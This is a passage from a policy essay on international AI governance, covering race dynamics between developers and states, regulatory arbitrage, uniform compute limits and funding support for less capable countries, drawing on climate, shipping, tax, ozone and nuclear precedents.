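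An AI compact should therefore keep a grade in force during an appeal, set a deadline for the decision, and automatically fill vacancies on the appeals panel if governments can't agree. A small group of cleared experts could hear evidence that involves military or commercial secrets. Developers would complain that a wrong grade could delay a release by weeks. That is a real drawback, but a successful appeal can end the delay, while no one can recall a dangerous open model once it has been released.

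Finally, **duties can rise gradually**, so that crossing any one line matters less. The Federal Reserve has observed that banks' scores tend to cluster near the top of a band, especially at the end of the year. It proposes to replace 100-point bands, which each add 0.5% of risk-weighted assets to a bank's capital surcharge, with 20-point bands that each add 0.1%. For a bank with $800 billion of risk-weighted assets, moving from 329 to 330 points now raises its capital requirement by $4 billion, and would raise it by $800 million under the proposal. The Federal Reserve was preparing to finalise its surcharge rules on 1 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

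Smaller steps also make cheating easier to deter. If the benefit of cheating to get under a threshold falls from 100 to 20 and inspectors still catch one cheat in five, the penalty needed to deter it falls from 400 to 80, which is much closer to what governments might impose on each other.

A compact could increase some duties gradually, such as a developer's contribution to a common fund, the number of inspection days or the detail of its reports. But a developer either releases a model or doesn't, so graders must make a yes-or-no decision about release, and making other duties gradual doesn't reduce the incentive to cheat on that decision.

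## Would lighter duties for some set off a race to the bottom?

A developer could legally escape heavy duties by moving to a country with lighter ones. Critics of lighter tiers worry that governments would weaken their rules to attract such developers, and that developers with heavier duties would cut their safety work to avoid falling behind.

The race between states and the race between AI developers have different causes. States compete for investment, and would do so even if AI were perfectly safe, while developers compete to build the most powerful systems first. A treaty with identical rules for every country could therefore end the competition between states, but developers would still compete with each other.

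### Developers racing to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

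A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards its rivals. At an enmity of 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains εse/μ. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster, which costs it ε/*n* on average. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

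**s = μ ÷ (e × n)**, up to a maximum of 1

Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, which means that capability can vary twice as much as safety, the chance of disaster is:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
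| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity make disaster more likely. There is an exception when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, because a weak, reckless team is then unlikely to win against a large field. A lighter tier would add to the danger if it brought in another team with a real chance of winning. A well-funded laboratory in a Gulf state might be such a team, but Malawi has no team like that. We can learn little from the model about countries that are years behind, since it draws every team's capability from the same range.

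The effect of information is awkward for a compact that would publish test results. But Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily, and disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm gets ahead of that research. If firms can hide new capabilities for a while, restraint is harder to sustain, because one can build a lead before the other responds.

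In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose only once, so learning that a rival is close only tempts them to take risks. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can slow down on the condition that the other does too, but they need information about each other to do that. The second model is closer to the situation of AI companies, which watch and respond to each other's releases every few months. Reporting to a compact would therefore probably help more than it hurt.

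Fudenberg and Koh also work out when restraint pays. Two firms that are level with each other and with safety research do better by keeping pace with it than by racing if:

**yearly risk of disaster ≥ (1 − speed of safety research) × yearly profit growth from racing**

If safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, and racing together would raise each firm's profits by 20% a year, the firms prefer to race unless the risk of catastrophe is at least 10% a year. Because they count only their own lost profits, they would race at risks that the public would find appalling. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has a bleaker result. In its model, the catastrophe would hit both sides equally whether or not they race, so it doesn't affect their choice, and they race however bad it would be.

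A treaty that restrained only some developers would reduce risk much less than one that restrained all of them, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026). Gan studies three laboratories in the period when AI systems take over AI research. If the laboratories race, they get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the share of computing power used for research would stretch the period to 69 months and lower the chance to 4.1%. If only one laboratory adopts the limit, the others slow down only partly, and the risk falls by much less.

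Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's worked example, so they are illustrations rather than forecasts. The comparison between policies is more useful. Making every laboratory devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, with no limit on speed, lowers the risk only to 53.6%. Gan therefore doubts that the White House accord of 29 September 2026 will slow anyone. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to safety controls and audits, but the accord has no penalties and no limit on speed. Basu (2026) summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

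An AI compact that only required tests would have the same weakness. It might catch dangerous models, but developers would still race, whether or not poorer countries had lighter duties.

### States competing for developers

Suppose two states, A and B, both want AI data centres and can choose strict or lax rules. The numbers show how well each state does, counting both investment and risk:

| | B is strict | B is lax |
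|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A is lax** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B is strict, A gets 4 from lax rules and 3 from strict ones. If B is lax, A gets 2 from lax rules and 1 from strict ones. Lax rules are better for A either way, and the same goes for B. So both choose lax rules and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both were strict.

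A shared floor, meaning a minimum standard that both states must keep, changes this if the penalty for breaking it is large enough. Suppose other members withhold trade or technology worth 1.5 from any state below the floor. A lax state then gets 2.5 if the other is strict and 0.5 if the other is lax, while a strict state still gets 3 and 1. Both states now prefer to be strict, as they would with any penalty above 1.

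A floor that applied only to A would leave A worse off than no floor. A would have to be strict, B would choose to be lax, and A would get 1 instead of 2. This is the simplest argument against a lighter tier, and a government in A's position would be right to refuse the deal.

Two states that deal with each other year after year might keep strict rules without a treaty. Suppose each would respond to a lax rival by being lax for good. A state that loosened its rules first would then get a payoff of 4 once and 2 every year afterwards, while staying strict would bring 3 every year. Staying strict is at least as good if the state values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's. But dozens of states could host AI, and it would be difficult for all of them to watch and punish one another.

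The argument also assumes that a lax state attracts developers. If no developers move there, the state gains nothing by being lax, and there is no race.

### When moving pays

A developer moves if:

**compliance cost saved > cost of moving + market access lost**

If a developer would save 100 by moving to a country with lighter duties, and moving costs 60, it moves and is 40 better off. If strict countries would then refuse to buy from it, and it would lose sales worth 50, moving costs 110 in total and it stays. But the developer has to believe they would refuse. If it sees only a 70% chance of losing those sales, its expected loss is 35, the total cost falls to 95, and it moves. It stays only if it puts the chance above 80%.

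The cost of testing alone gives a developer little reason to move to a country with lighter duties, since a $5 million testing programme is small next to the cost of training a frontier model. Waiting for the results can cost much more. If a new model would earn $100 million a month, a three-month wait costs the developer $300 million, sixty times as much as the tests. A compact could therefore keep developers from moving partly by making its tests quick.

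A company can rent a cluster abroad fairly cheaply and leave its researchers at home, but moving the researchers and headquarters is much harder.

### Do companies really relocate?

Climate policy offers the most evidence. Economists use the term carbon leakage for emissions that rise in one place because another place has restricted them. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, reviewed 64 studies of schemes that make companies hold a permit for each tonne they emit. Studies that simulated the effects gave an average leakage rate of 27%, so for every 100 tonnes cut, 27 would reappear elsewhere. Studies of what companies actually did gave a more mixed picture:

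| What might shift | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| International trade | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.09 |
| Emissions within a company | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 |
| Investment | 1.07 | 0.54 to 1.59 |

The studies measured different things, so the sizes of the effects can't be compared across rows, but only the interval for investment excludes zero. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) used regional emissions data from 1,122 multinationals to study shifts within companies. Chen and colleagues count it among the studies that found no significant shift. They report that *Environmental policy and investment location* (D'Arcangelo and Galeotti, 2025) found some investment leakage under the European scheme, mostly in polluting industries and small overall.

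Cheap permits may explain why there was so little movement. The German environment agency, Umweltbundesamt (2026), points to low carbon prices and government measures to prevent leakage. But low prices can't be the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues found that investment moved away from China's pilot schemes even when permits cost about $5 a tonne.

Research on "pollution havens", countries that attract dirty industry with weak rules, also finds that the effect of rules depends on the type of business. Carril-Caccia, Cuadros and Milgram Baleix (2026), in *Environmental regulation and FDI*, analysed 79,696 foreign investment projects in manufacturing from 2003 to 2018. Strict rules had no consistent effect on the total. But when rich countries tightened their rules, projects in dirty industries shifted towards low- and middle-income countries. New clean projects tended to go to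 countries with strict rules. The researchers measured strictness by surveying business executives, so some of the differences may reflect opinion.

AI training looks more like the cases where investment moved. A steelworks stays where it is for decades, but AI developers keep building new clusters and can choose a new country each time. They still need cheap power, chips and political protection, and these may matter more to them than a country's safety rules.

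Shipping shows what happens when businesses can move between jurisdictions at almost no cost. An owner can register a ship in a foreign country, whose government is then responsible for enforcing safety rules on board. Countries that accept foreign owners' ships are called open registries or, pejoratively, flags of convenience. According to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026), Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register about 45% of the world's cargo capacity, while the largest owners are in Greece, China and Japan.

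Vuillemey's *Evading Corporate Responsibilities* describes shipping firms that avoid responsibility by putting each ship in its own subsidiary and changing its flag for the last voyage to the scrapyard. An AI company could put each model in a separate subsidiary for similar reasons, so duties should apply to the whole corporate group.

But shipping standards didn't collapse. DeSombre, in *Flagging Standards*, found a race to the middle. Ports, unions and other organisations shut out substandard ships, so open registries raised their standards, while traditional maritime states lowered theirs somewhat. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the five largest open registries now have at most one bad mark each on 19 criteria. The shipowners' association compiled that table, so it may be generous. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho (2025) also accepts that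 small states can be responsible flag states, but describes newer "flags of deceit" that serve a "dark fleet". Exclusion from ordinary ports evidently has less effect on owners who don't need them.

The best-known case of AI training moving abroad was a response to American export controls, not safety rules. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train models on Nvidia chips that the controls kept out of China. The case shows how easily a developer can move a training run when it has a strong enough reason.

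Clear public cases of developers moving their training to avoid safety rules are hard to find. This is only mildly reassuring, because developers have had few such rules to avoid. Europe's duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

### Making it pointless to move

A compact can reduce what a developer saves by moving or increase what it loses. Duties reduce the saving if they apply wherever the developer trains its models. If the US government made American companies test their frontier models wherever they trained them, a company that rented a cluster in a lax country would still have to run the tests. To avoid them, it would have to move the whole company, which would cost much more.

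Host states' duties, such as registering large clusters, would help cover developers whose home governments don't enforce the rules. They would also remove most of the reason to be a lax host, since a state can't attract business with an exemption it has no power to grant. A company founded in a country outside the compact, with its own chips, would escape both home-state and host-state duties.

Trade limits increase the loss from moving production outside a treaty. Members of the Montreal Protocol had to stop importing the main ozone-destroying chemicals, including CFCs, from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They later stopped importing products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-member that could show it was following the rules anyway was exempt, so refusing to sign did not by itself trigger the limits. A factory owner who moved to a non-member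 country to keep making CFCs would have lost most of the world's customers.

An AI compact could similarly bar members from exporting advanced chips to non-members that didn't follow its rules, and from buying AI services from them. The chip ban would be stronger because few companies make the chips, while services are harder to police. In 1993, the protocol's members decided that it wasn't feasible to ban imports of goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs. Customs officers would also struggle to identify software written with an unlicensed model.

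How well these measures work also depends on who joins. In the simulations that Chen and colleagues reviewed, covering another 10 percentage points of the world's emissions lowered leakage by nearly 5 points. One study they cite predicted that leakage from a European scheme would fall from 28% to 3% if China took part. A trade ban by an AI compact without the United States would hurt its members more than it hurt American developers, who have the chips. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain could use its G20 presidency to promote global guardrails, but only if the United States and China take part.

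Countries can set import and procurement conditions without a developer state's consent. The Strategic Foresight Group proposes this kind of demand-side governance, with conditions that could include risk assessments, certificates and insurance. ICT4Peace reports that speakers at the launch of the group's report said countries in the Global South could bargain with their minerals as well as their markets and government purchases.

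The main difficulty is market size. In the example above, a developer stays if it would lose more than 40 in sales by leaving. A country whose market is worth 10 can't make it stay, but five such countries acting together can. A developer might also leave a market altogether. Meta said in 2024 that it would withhold its next multimodal Llama models from the European Union because it found the rules unpredictable. If a market of 450 million people can't be sure of keeping a supplier, a small country acting alone can be even less sure.

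Import conditions also come too late for some dangers because, like any rule tied to release, they don't cover models that a company uses only internally. An importing country can stop its hospitals from buying an untested model, but it can't easily stop people from downloading one. The conditions would work best for expensive commercial services, where developers want the sale and governments can see it.

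### The lesson of the minimum tax

Governments have tried to stop a similar race to lower corporate taxes. In 2021, more than 135 agreed that multinational groups with yearly revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15% tax in every country where they operate. If a group pays less in one country, another government can collect the difference.

Suppose a subsidiary earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%. It pays €5 million there, and a €10 million top-up brings the total to €15 million. The host country can collect the top-up itself. If it doesn't, the parent company's home country can, and if neither does, other countries where the group operates can. The group gains nothing from the low rate, and the host loses revenue by keeping it. No country has to agree to raise its taxes for this to work.

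An AI compact could copy that order. If the host state didn't make a developer test its model, the home state would, and if the home state didn't, countries that wanted to use the model could demand the tests before letting it in. A state would then gain little from lax rules, much as a low tax rate no longer attracts profits.

The tax also has large exceptions. Companies can exclude some profit in proportion to their payroll and physical assets, which favours businesses with expensive buildings and machines, including data centres. A January 2026 deal also exempts groups with American parents from foreign top-up taxes on profits earned outside the taxing country, though host countries can still collect their own minimum tax. The United States had objected to the original rules and threatened to retaliate. It could well demand the same exemption for its AI companies, which matter most here.

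There are two other reasons to expect less from a top-up rule for AI. Governments earn money by collecting a top-up tax, but they would have to spend money to inspect another country's models. Tax is also still worth collecting late, whereas testing an open model is worth little once the model has been released, so home states would have to demand tests before release without waiting to see whether the host did.

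### The case for the same limits everywhere

Some people think any lighter tier is a mistake. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose halting the development of more capable general AI, possibly for decades, because they believe AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction. They argue that the halt has to cover every country, since the next developer in line would otherwise carry on. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

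Their limits are the same for everyone:

- nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP
- runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring
- any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility
- research that would make general AI more capable is off limits

Members would keep chips away from countries that refused to join. If that failed, they could impose sanctions and eventually take stronger measures to disrupt the work. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for this doesn't exist yet, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building.

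The catch-up argument is strong. If the leader stops and training efficiency improves three- to sixfold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power can catch up in one to two years. A lighter tier that allowed larger training runs would therefore put its members at the frontier, and the best researchers and investors would probably follow them. The states that had stopped would then have to choose between starting again and falling behind. Even in the version of Fudenberg and Koh's model where firms show restraint, a firm that is behind moves at full speed until it catches up.

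The risk of a race to the bottom is a good reason to refuse any country a higher ceiling on dangerous training. It is a much weaker reason to refuse a poor country extra time to set up an accident-reporting system, because the delay wouldn't help anyone build a frontier model. A compact can have one limit for everyone and still vary deadlines, fees and support.

Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, suggest tiers that depend on the AI system: low-risk systems need no international regulation, riskier ones need a licence, very risky ones belong in a joint international laboratory, and the most dangerous are banned until someone can make them safe. The rules could start with a small group of states but would eventually apply to every country, so no state could offer a lighter tier.

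Identical limits can also have unequal effects. Training Apertus, the Swiss universities' open model, took about six times as much computing power as Scher and colleagues would allow. Under their proposed agreement, a group of African universities could not train a similar model, while American and Chinese companies could go on selling the far stronger ones they already had. Governments that had never had a chance to build such models would probably want something in return for agreeing not to.

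The remaining disagreement is about how much training compute it takes to make a dangerous model. If a training run of 10^24 FLOP could lead to an AI that humans can't control, a low limit is justified even though it is unfair to universities, and a compact based on testing would be far too weak. If the danger is mostly in models near the frontier, a common testing threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover most of it and leave small developers alone. Scher and colleagues choose a low limit because nobody knows which is true, and the harm from setting it too high would be irreversible. Their caution is reasonable, but it is easier to defend for a halt of a few years than for one of several decades.

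Critics of lighter tiers are right, though, that delaying a country's duties can create a haven. If a country has five years' grace and attracts a frontier developer in the second year, the developer could work there for three years before the duties begin. The country's grace period for testing and for registering clusters should therefore end before the first large training run starts.

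## How could less capable states take part without being shut out?

A common limit on dangerous training would keep any country from becoming a haven for it, but a government with no frontier developer might see the limit as a way to keep the current leaders ahead. A compact could exclude such a country by giving it no say in the rules, imposing costs it can't afford, or stopping it from ever catching up. These problems need separate remedies, because a country could have a vote but no money for inspectors, or a well-funded regulator but no way to buy chips.

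### Who has had a say so far

In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a UN advisory body checked which countries were party to seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles and the declaration from the 2023 safety summit at Bletchley Park. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States were party to all seven. Another 118 countries were party to none, including 48 of Africa's 54.

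The G7 and the G20 each wrote one of the seven texts, and outsiders couldn't join those, so absence from the texts doesn't mean that 118 governments turned down invitations. Nearly all the texts are non-binding, so staying outside had few legal consequences. The main loss for the absent countries was influence over early definitions, which later laws tend to reuse. The EU's AI Act, for example, defines an AI system in much the same way as the OECD does.

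China has since offered many of these countries another forum. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* reports that eight more joined soon after and that most members are in Asia, Africa and Latin America. WAICO is outside the UN system. Its founders include Brazil, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Russia, and Caixin Global (2026) lists several others.

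Brazil, Indonesia and Russia belong to the G20, so they weren't among the 118. Even if all 34 other WAICO members were, 84 of the 118 would still be outside WAICO. The organisation was still settling its leadership and governance when SESEC described it, so it's too early to tell how much influence a member like Ethiopia will have over a body that China founded and hosts.

### What governments asked for in September 2026

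Several leaders used the UN's September meetings to demand a say in AI rules. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". South Africa wanted an African role in writing the rules and linked this to the continent's minerals. The foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo told the Security Council that developing countries shouldn't simply receive standards they had hardly helped to write, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026).

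Pakistan was more worried about never catching up. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, took seriously the calls to slow frontier AI but said that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reports his argument that if a few countries set the pace while restrictions hold others back, existing gaps will widen and a safety agenda could turn into a strategy of exclusion.

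Whether Dar is right depends on how a compact slows developers. Suppose one developer has 100,000 chips and another has 1,000, and the compact lets each add at most 50% a year. After three years of maximum growth, they have 337,500 and 3,375. The leader is still 100 times larger, and the follower couldn't have closed the gap even with unlimited money. A ceiling of 100,000 chips for every developer would also slow the leader but leave the follower free to catch up. Pakistan's objection is therefore strong against limits on growth but weak against a common ceiling.

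India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem", including by developing its own models. A compact can respect that right and still require tests, provided an Indian model faces the same tests as an American one. Malaysia's foreign minister objected that the Global South "cannot simply become a destination for data centres" while others make the decisions, according to IANS's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026).

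Nigeria and Argentina were more hostile to restriction, though not equally. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, told the assembly, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." In the full speech, published in Premium Times' *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)* (2026), he compares AI to a knife that can kill in an attacker's hands and save a life in a surgeon's. He doesn't mention regulation, so the speech doesn't show that Nigeria opposes testing.

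CNN Chile's *Milei promete ante la ONU poca regulación y beneficios fiscales* (2026) reports that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised no preventive regulation, limited liability for companies that operate with AI agents, and tax breaks. His government also wants to create a type of company that needs no employees for its ordinary operations. Argentina is advertising itself as a place with few rules rather than asking for help to meet common ones, and money for a regulator probably wouldn't change its position.

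President Trump rejected calls for international regulation of AI and said that existing American institutions could deal with any risk, according to Perfil's *Trump rechaza llamados a crear una regulación internacional de la IA* (2026). At the Security Council, American officials opposed international controls while China called for shared governance (The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026)). The American position matters to poorer countries because the United States' share of a support fund would be about 22% if the fund used the UN's scale of contributions.

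### What the ozone fund bought

The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries extra years to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals. In 1990 its members also agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays the "agreed incremental costs" of complying, meaning the extra cost compared with carrying on as before.

Suppose a refrigerator factory has to stop using CFCs. New equipment costs $700,000, the substitute refrigerant adds $100,000 during the changeover, and more efficient production saves $50,000, so the incremental cost is $750,000. If foreigners own 40% of the factory, the Montreal Protocol's fund pays only for the locally owned 60%, or $450,000. An AI fund would need a similar deduction so that it didn't subsidise the local branch of a rich American or Chinese company.

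By the early 2020s the fund had approved roughly $4 billion for thousands of projects in more than 140 countries. Rich countries pay the contributions, but all the protocol's members together decide the budget, normally every three years. The 2024–2026 budget is $965 million. The fund has paid for new factory equipment, training for repair technicians, and the closure of chemical plants. China, for instance, got $150 million to shut down its CFC production over about a decade, in instalments that depended on verified cuts.

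The fund also pays for small government ozone offices, which license imports, collect data and send reports. From 2015 the minimum grant for such an office was $42,500 a year, and the fund has since raised it. These offices are probably the most useful precedent for AI, because most poor countries will need a few competent officials long before they need a testing laboratory.

Developing countries ended nearly all their CFC use on schedule, though not only because of the fund. Payment and verification did not prevent all cheating. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, and researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery. An AI fund would also need outside checks on what it had paid for, although atmospheric monitoring can't detect an unreported training run.

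Recipient countries share control over how the fund spends its money. Its executive committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from developed countries. If they can't reach consensus, a decision needs two thirds of the votes and a majority within each group. If the seven members from developed countries won over three of the others, they would have 10 of the 14 votes, enough for two thirds, but the proposal would still fail because three isn't a majority of seven.

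### Why many states think the nuclear promise fell short

The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty is vaguer. Article IV recognises every party's "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and promises the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, but it doesn't specify a sum, a date or a fund.

The IAEA does help countries use radiation to treat cancer, breed hardier crops and control insects. But its Technical Cooperation Fund relies on voluntary contributions, with a target a little above €90 million a year. That target averages around €600,000 for each of about 150 recipients.

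The resentment is mostly about export controls. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on what its members may sell, and they became especially reluctant to sell plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. Many developing countries that had already signed the treaty saw the group as a cartel of sellers changing its terms. In 2008 the group exempted India, which allowed nuclear trade with a country that had refused to join the treaty.

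The exporters had good reasons to refuse to share some nuclear technology. An enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs, and the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from a Dutch civilian project. The exporters' mistake was partly in the treaty's wording, which promised broad access without saying which technologies were too dangerous to share, so every later refusal looked like a broken promise.

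Stauffacher concludes that access to AI must be "real, funded, and early". The comparison with the ozone fund supports this. It also suggests that the compact should specify in advance what it won't supply, so that governments know what they would get before deciding whether to sign.

### A map that ranked friends as well as capacity

The clearest attempt to classify countries for AI policy came from the United States, acting alone. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled exports of advanced chips worldwide.

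| Group | Members | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 allies and partners | No national cap |
| Middle | Most other countries | By default, about 50,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100 through 2027 |
| Bottom | About two dozen, including China, Russia and Iran | Almost none |

A country in the middle group could double its cap by signing a security agreement with the United States. Companies could also get larger allowances by meeting security standards, and orders of up to about 1,700 chips a year didn't count towards the cap.

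The rule's groups mainly reflected alliances, export controls and the risk that a country would pass chips on to China, rather than AI capacity. Norway and New Zealand were in the top group without a frontier developer. China was in the bottom group despite having the world's second-greatest capacity. Ten members of the European Union were in the top group, and the other 17 were in the middle one with Switzerland, whose universities built Apertus.

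The cap of 50,000 chips would have had little effect on the poorest countries, because they couldn't have bought enough chips to reach it. At about $31,000 each, the chips alone would have cost $1.6 billion, more than Malawi could have afforded. The rule would have constrained countries such as the United Arab Emirates, India and Malaysia, which had money or large building plans. It would still have allowed them to train a frontier model, since 50,000 chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 58 days under the assumptions used earlier.

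The caps never took effect, so there is no evidence of how well the rule would have worked. The Trump administration announced its withdrawal on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, and complained that it would have downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status". The reaction suggests that governments care about their place on a list even when they are far from reaching the practical limit. The rule also had no numerical test for joining the top group, so a middle-group country couldn't know what it would take to move up.

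### What could a compact offer?

**Help adapting open models** is the cheapest offer. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of text in a local language takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^9 = 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 290 chip-hours, which costs less than $600 at $2 an hour. Collecting and checking the text costs far more, and so does paying people to turn the model into something a clinic can use. Latam-GPT, a Latin American project led from Chile, adapted an open American model on a reported budget of about $550,000, mostly from the region's development bank.

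This works only as long as others keep releasing good open models. Chatham House describes the resulting choice between American proprietary systems and Chinese open ones. Public models like Switzerland's Apertus would give countries a third option, though Apertus is far weaker than the leading models.

**Shared computing centres** help with work too large for one university. The European Union paid roughly half of the €200 million or so that the LUMI supercomputer in Finland cost, and ten countries paid the rest in return for shares of its time. India's government has made tens of thousands of chips available to its researchers and start-ups at subsidised rates, under a programme worth about $1.25 billion. Chatham House also mentions Brazil's AI plan, which supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners, and an African "AI factory" initiative that charges in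 local currencies. Without local pricing, a falling currency can double a laboratory's computing bill in a bad year.

A modest regional centre with 1,000 chips would need about $31 million for the chips, plus buildings, networks and more than a megawatt of reliable power. Power may be the harder part. The host would also have to share computing time fairly, and its neighbours might doubt that it would. The states involved should therefore agree on voting rules and guaranteed hours before the centre opens.

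Poor countries also need money for regulators. A team of ten might cost $500,000 a year, including training and travel. It could use other institutes' test results, handle incident reports and advise ministries on what to buy. It couldn't test frontier models and shouldn't try. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests them, has a budget of about £66 million a year, and few countries could match that.

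Common test methods would also reduce costs for developers. A Kenyan company that needed a $50,000 certificate in each of six countries would pay $300,000, but only $50,000 if the six accepted one another's certificates. Chatham House expects such coordination to help developers in less advanced countries most, and gives 2027 as the target date for the minimum level of compatibility that Costa Rica proposed.

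Less capable states can also get training. China is giving developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses, according to Tsinghua CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026). Stauffacher warns that short workshops achieve little if the best graduates then leave for better salaries, and recommends research grants that people can hold at universities in their own countries.

A basic package might cost about $3.25 million per country each year. This assumes $500,000 for a regulator, $1 million for adapting models, and about $1.75 million for constant use of 100 chips at $2 an hour each. Covering all 118 countries outside the seven initiatives would cost about $384 million a year, slightly more than the ozone fund's current budget. These amounts are only illustrative, and some of the 118 countries are rich enough to pay for themselves.

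UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a global AI fund of $3 billion, enough to pay for the package for nearly eight years. But the UN report on the subject that Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh cite is about "voluntary" financing, which left the nuclear fund so small. A levy on developers would be more reliable. A 1% levy on Anthropic's computing spending alone would raise almost $400 million a year, at the rate of spending Epoch AI estimated for the third quarter of 2026. But only the US government could make Anthropic pay, and it currently shows no interest in doing so.

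**Votes and seats** cost the least and may be the hardest to negotiate. The ozone fund's double majority, with developer states as one group and all other states as the other, would suit decisions about money and perhaps about thresholds. It would work badly in an emergency, since either group could delay action against a dangerous model. A seat is also of little use to a ministry that can't afford to send anyone. Stauffacher therefore wants funding for developing countries' officials and researchers to attend, including a permanent presence in Geneva.

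### Could support spread dangerous abilities?

The main objection to all this help is that it might give more people the means to build something dangerous. Whether it would depends on the kind of access a country gets.

| Access | What it allows | Can anyone withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| A model on the developer's own computers | Asking questions and building services | Yes, by closing the account |
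| An open model and help adapting it | Changing the model and running it privately | No |
| Time on a shared cluster | Training small or medium-sized models | Yes, by stopping the job |
| A large cluster, frontier methods and expert staff | Training a frontier model | Not easily |

The basic package doesn't require the last row. A hospital can use a model to read X-rays without learning how its developer trained it, much as it can use a radiation source without owning an enrichment plant. Helping people adapt a model that anyone can already download also adds little danger, as long as the fund doesn't pay for removing safeguards or training models on dangerous biology.

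A regional centre could limit its own risk by restricting each project to a quarter of its 1,000 chips for at most 90 days. The largest possible run would then be about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is less than a tenth of the suggested threshold for testing and below the 10^24 limit that Scher and colleagues want for the whole world. Training a public model the size of Apertus would occupy the entire centre for six months, so its developers would have to ask the centre's board for an exception, and the board could demand tests first.

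The separation between using models and building them isn't perfect. Use can be dangerous too, since a model can help with biological weapons without teaching anyone to train another model. Subsidised accounts should therefore have the same safeguards and misuse checks as commercial ones. Strong models also speed up AI research, so being able to use them gives some help to people who want to build their own. Because training keeps getting cheaper, the centre's limits would need the same regular reviews as the compact's thresholds.

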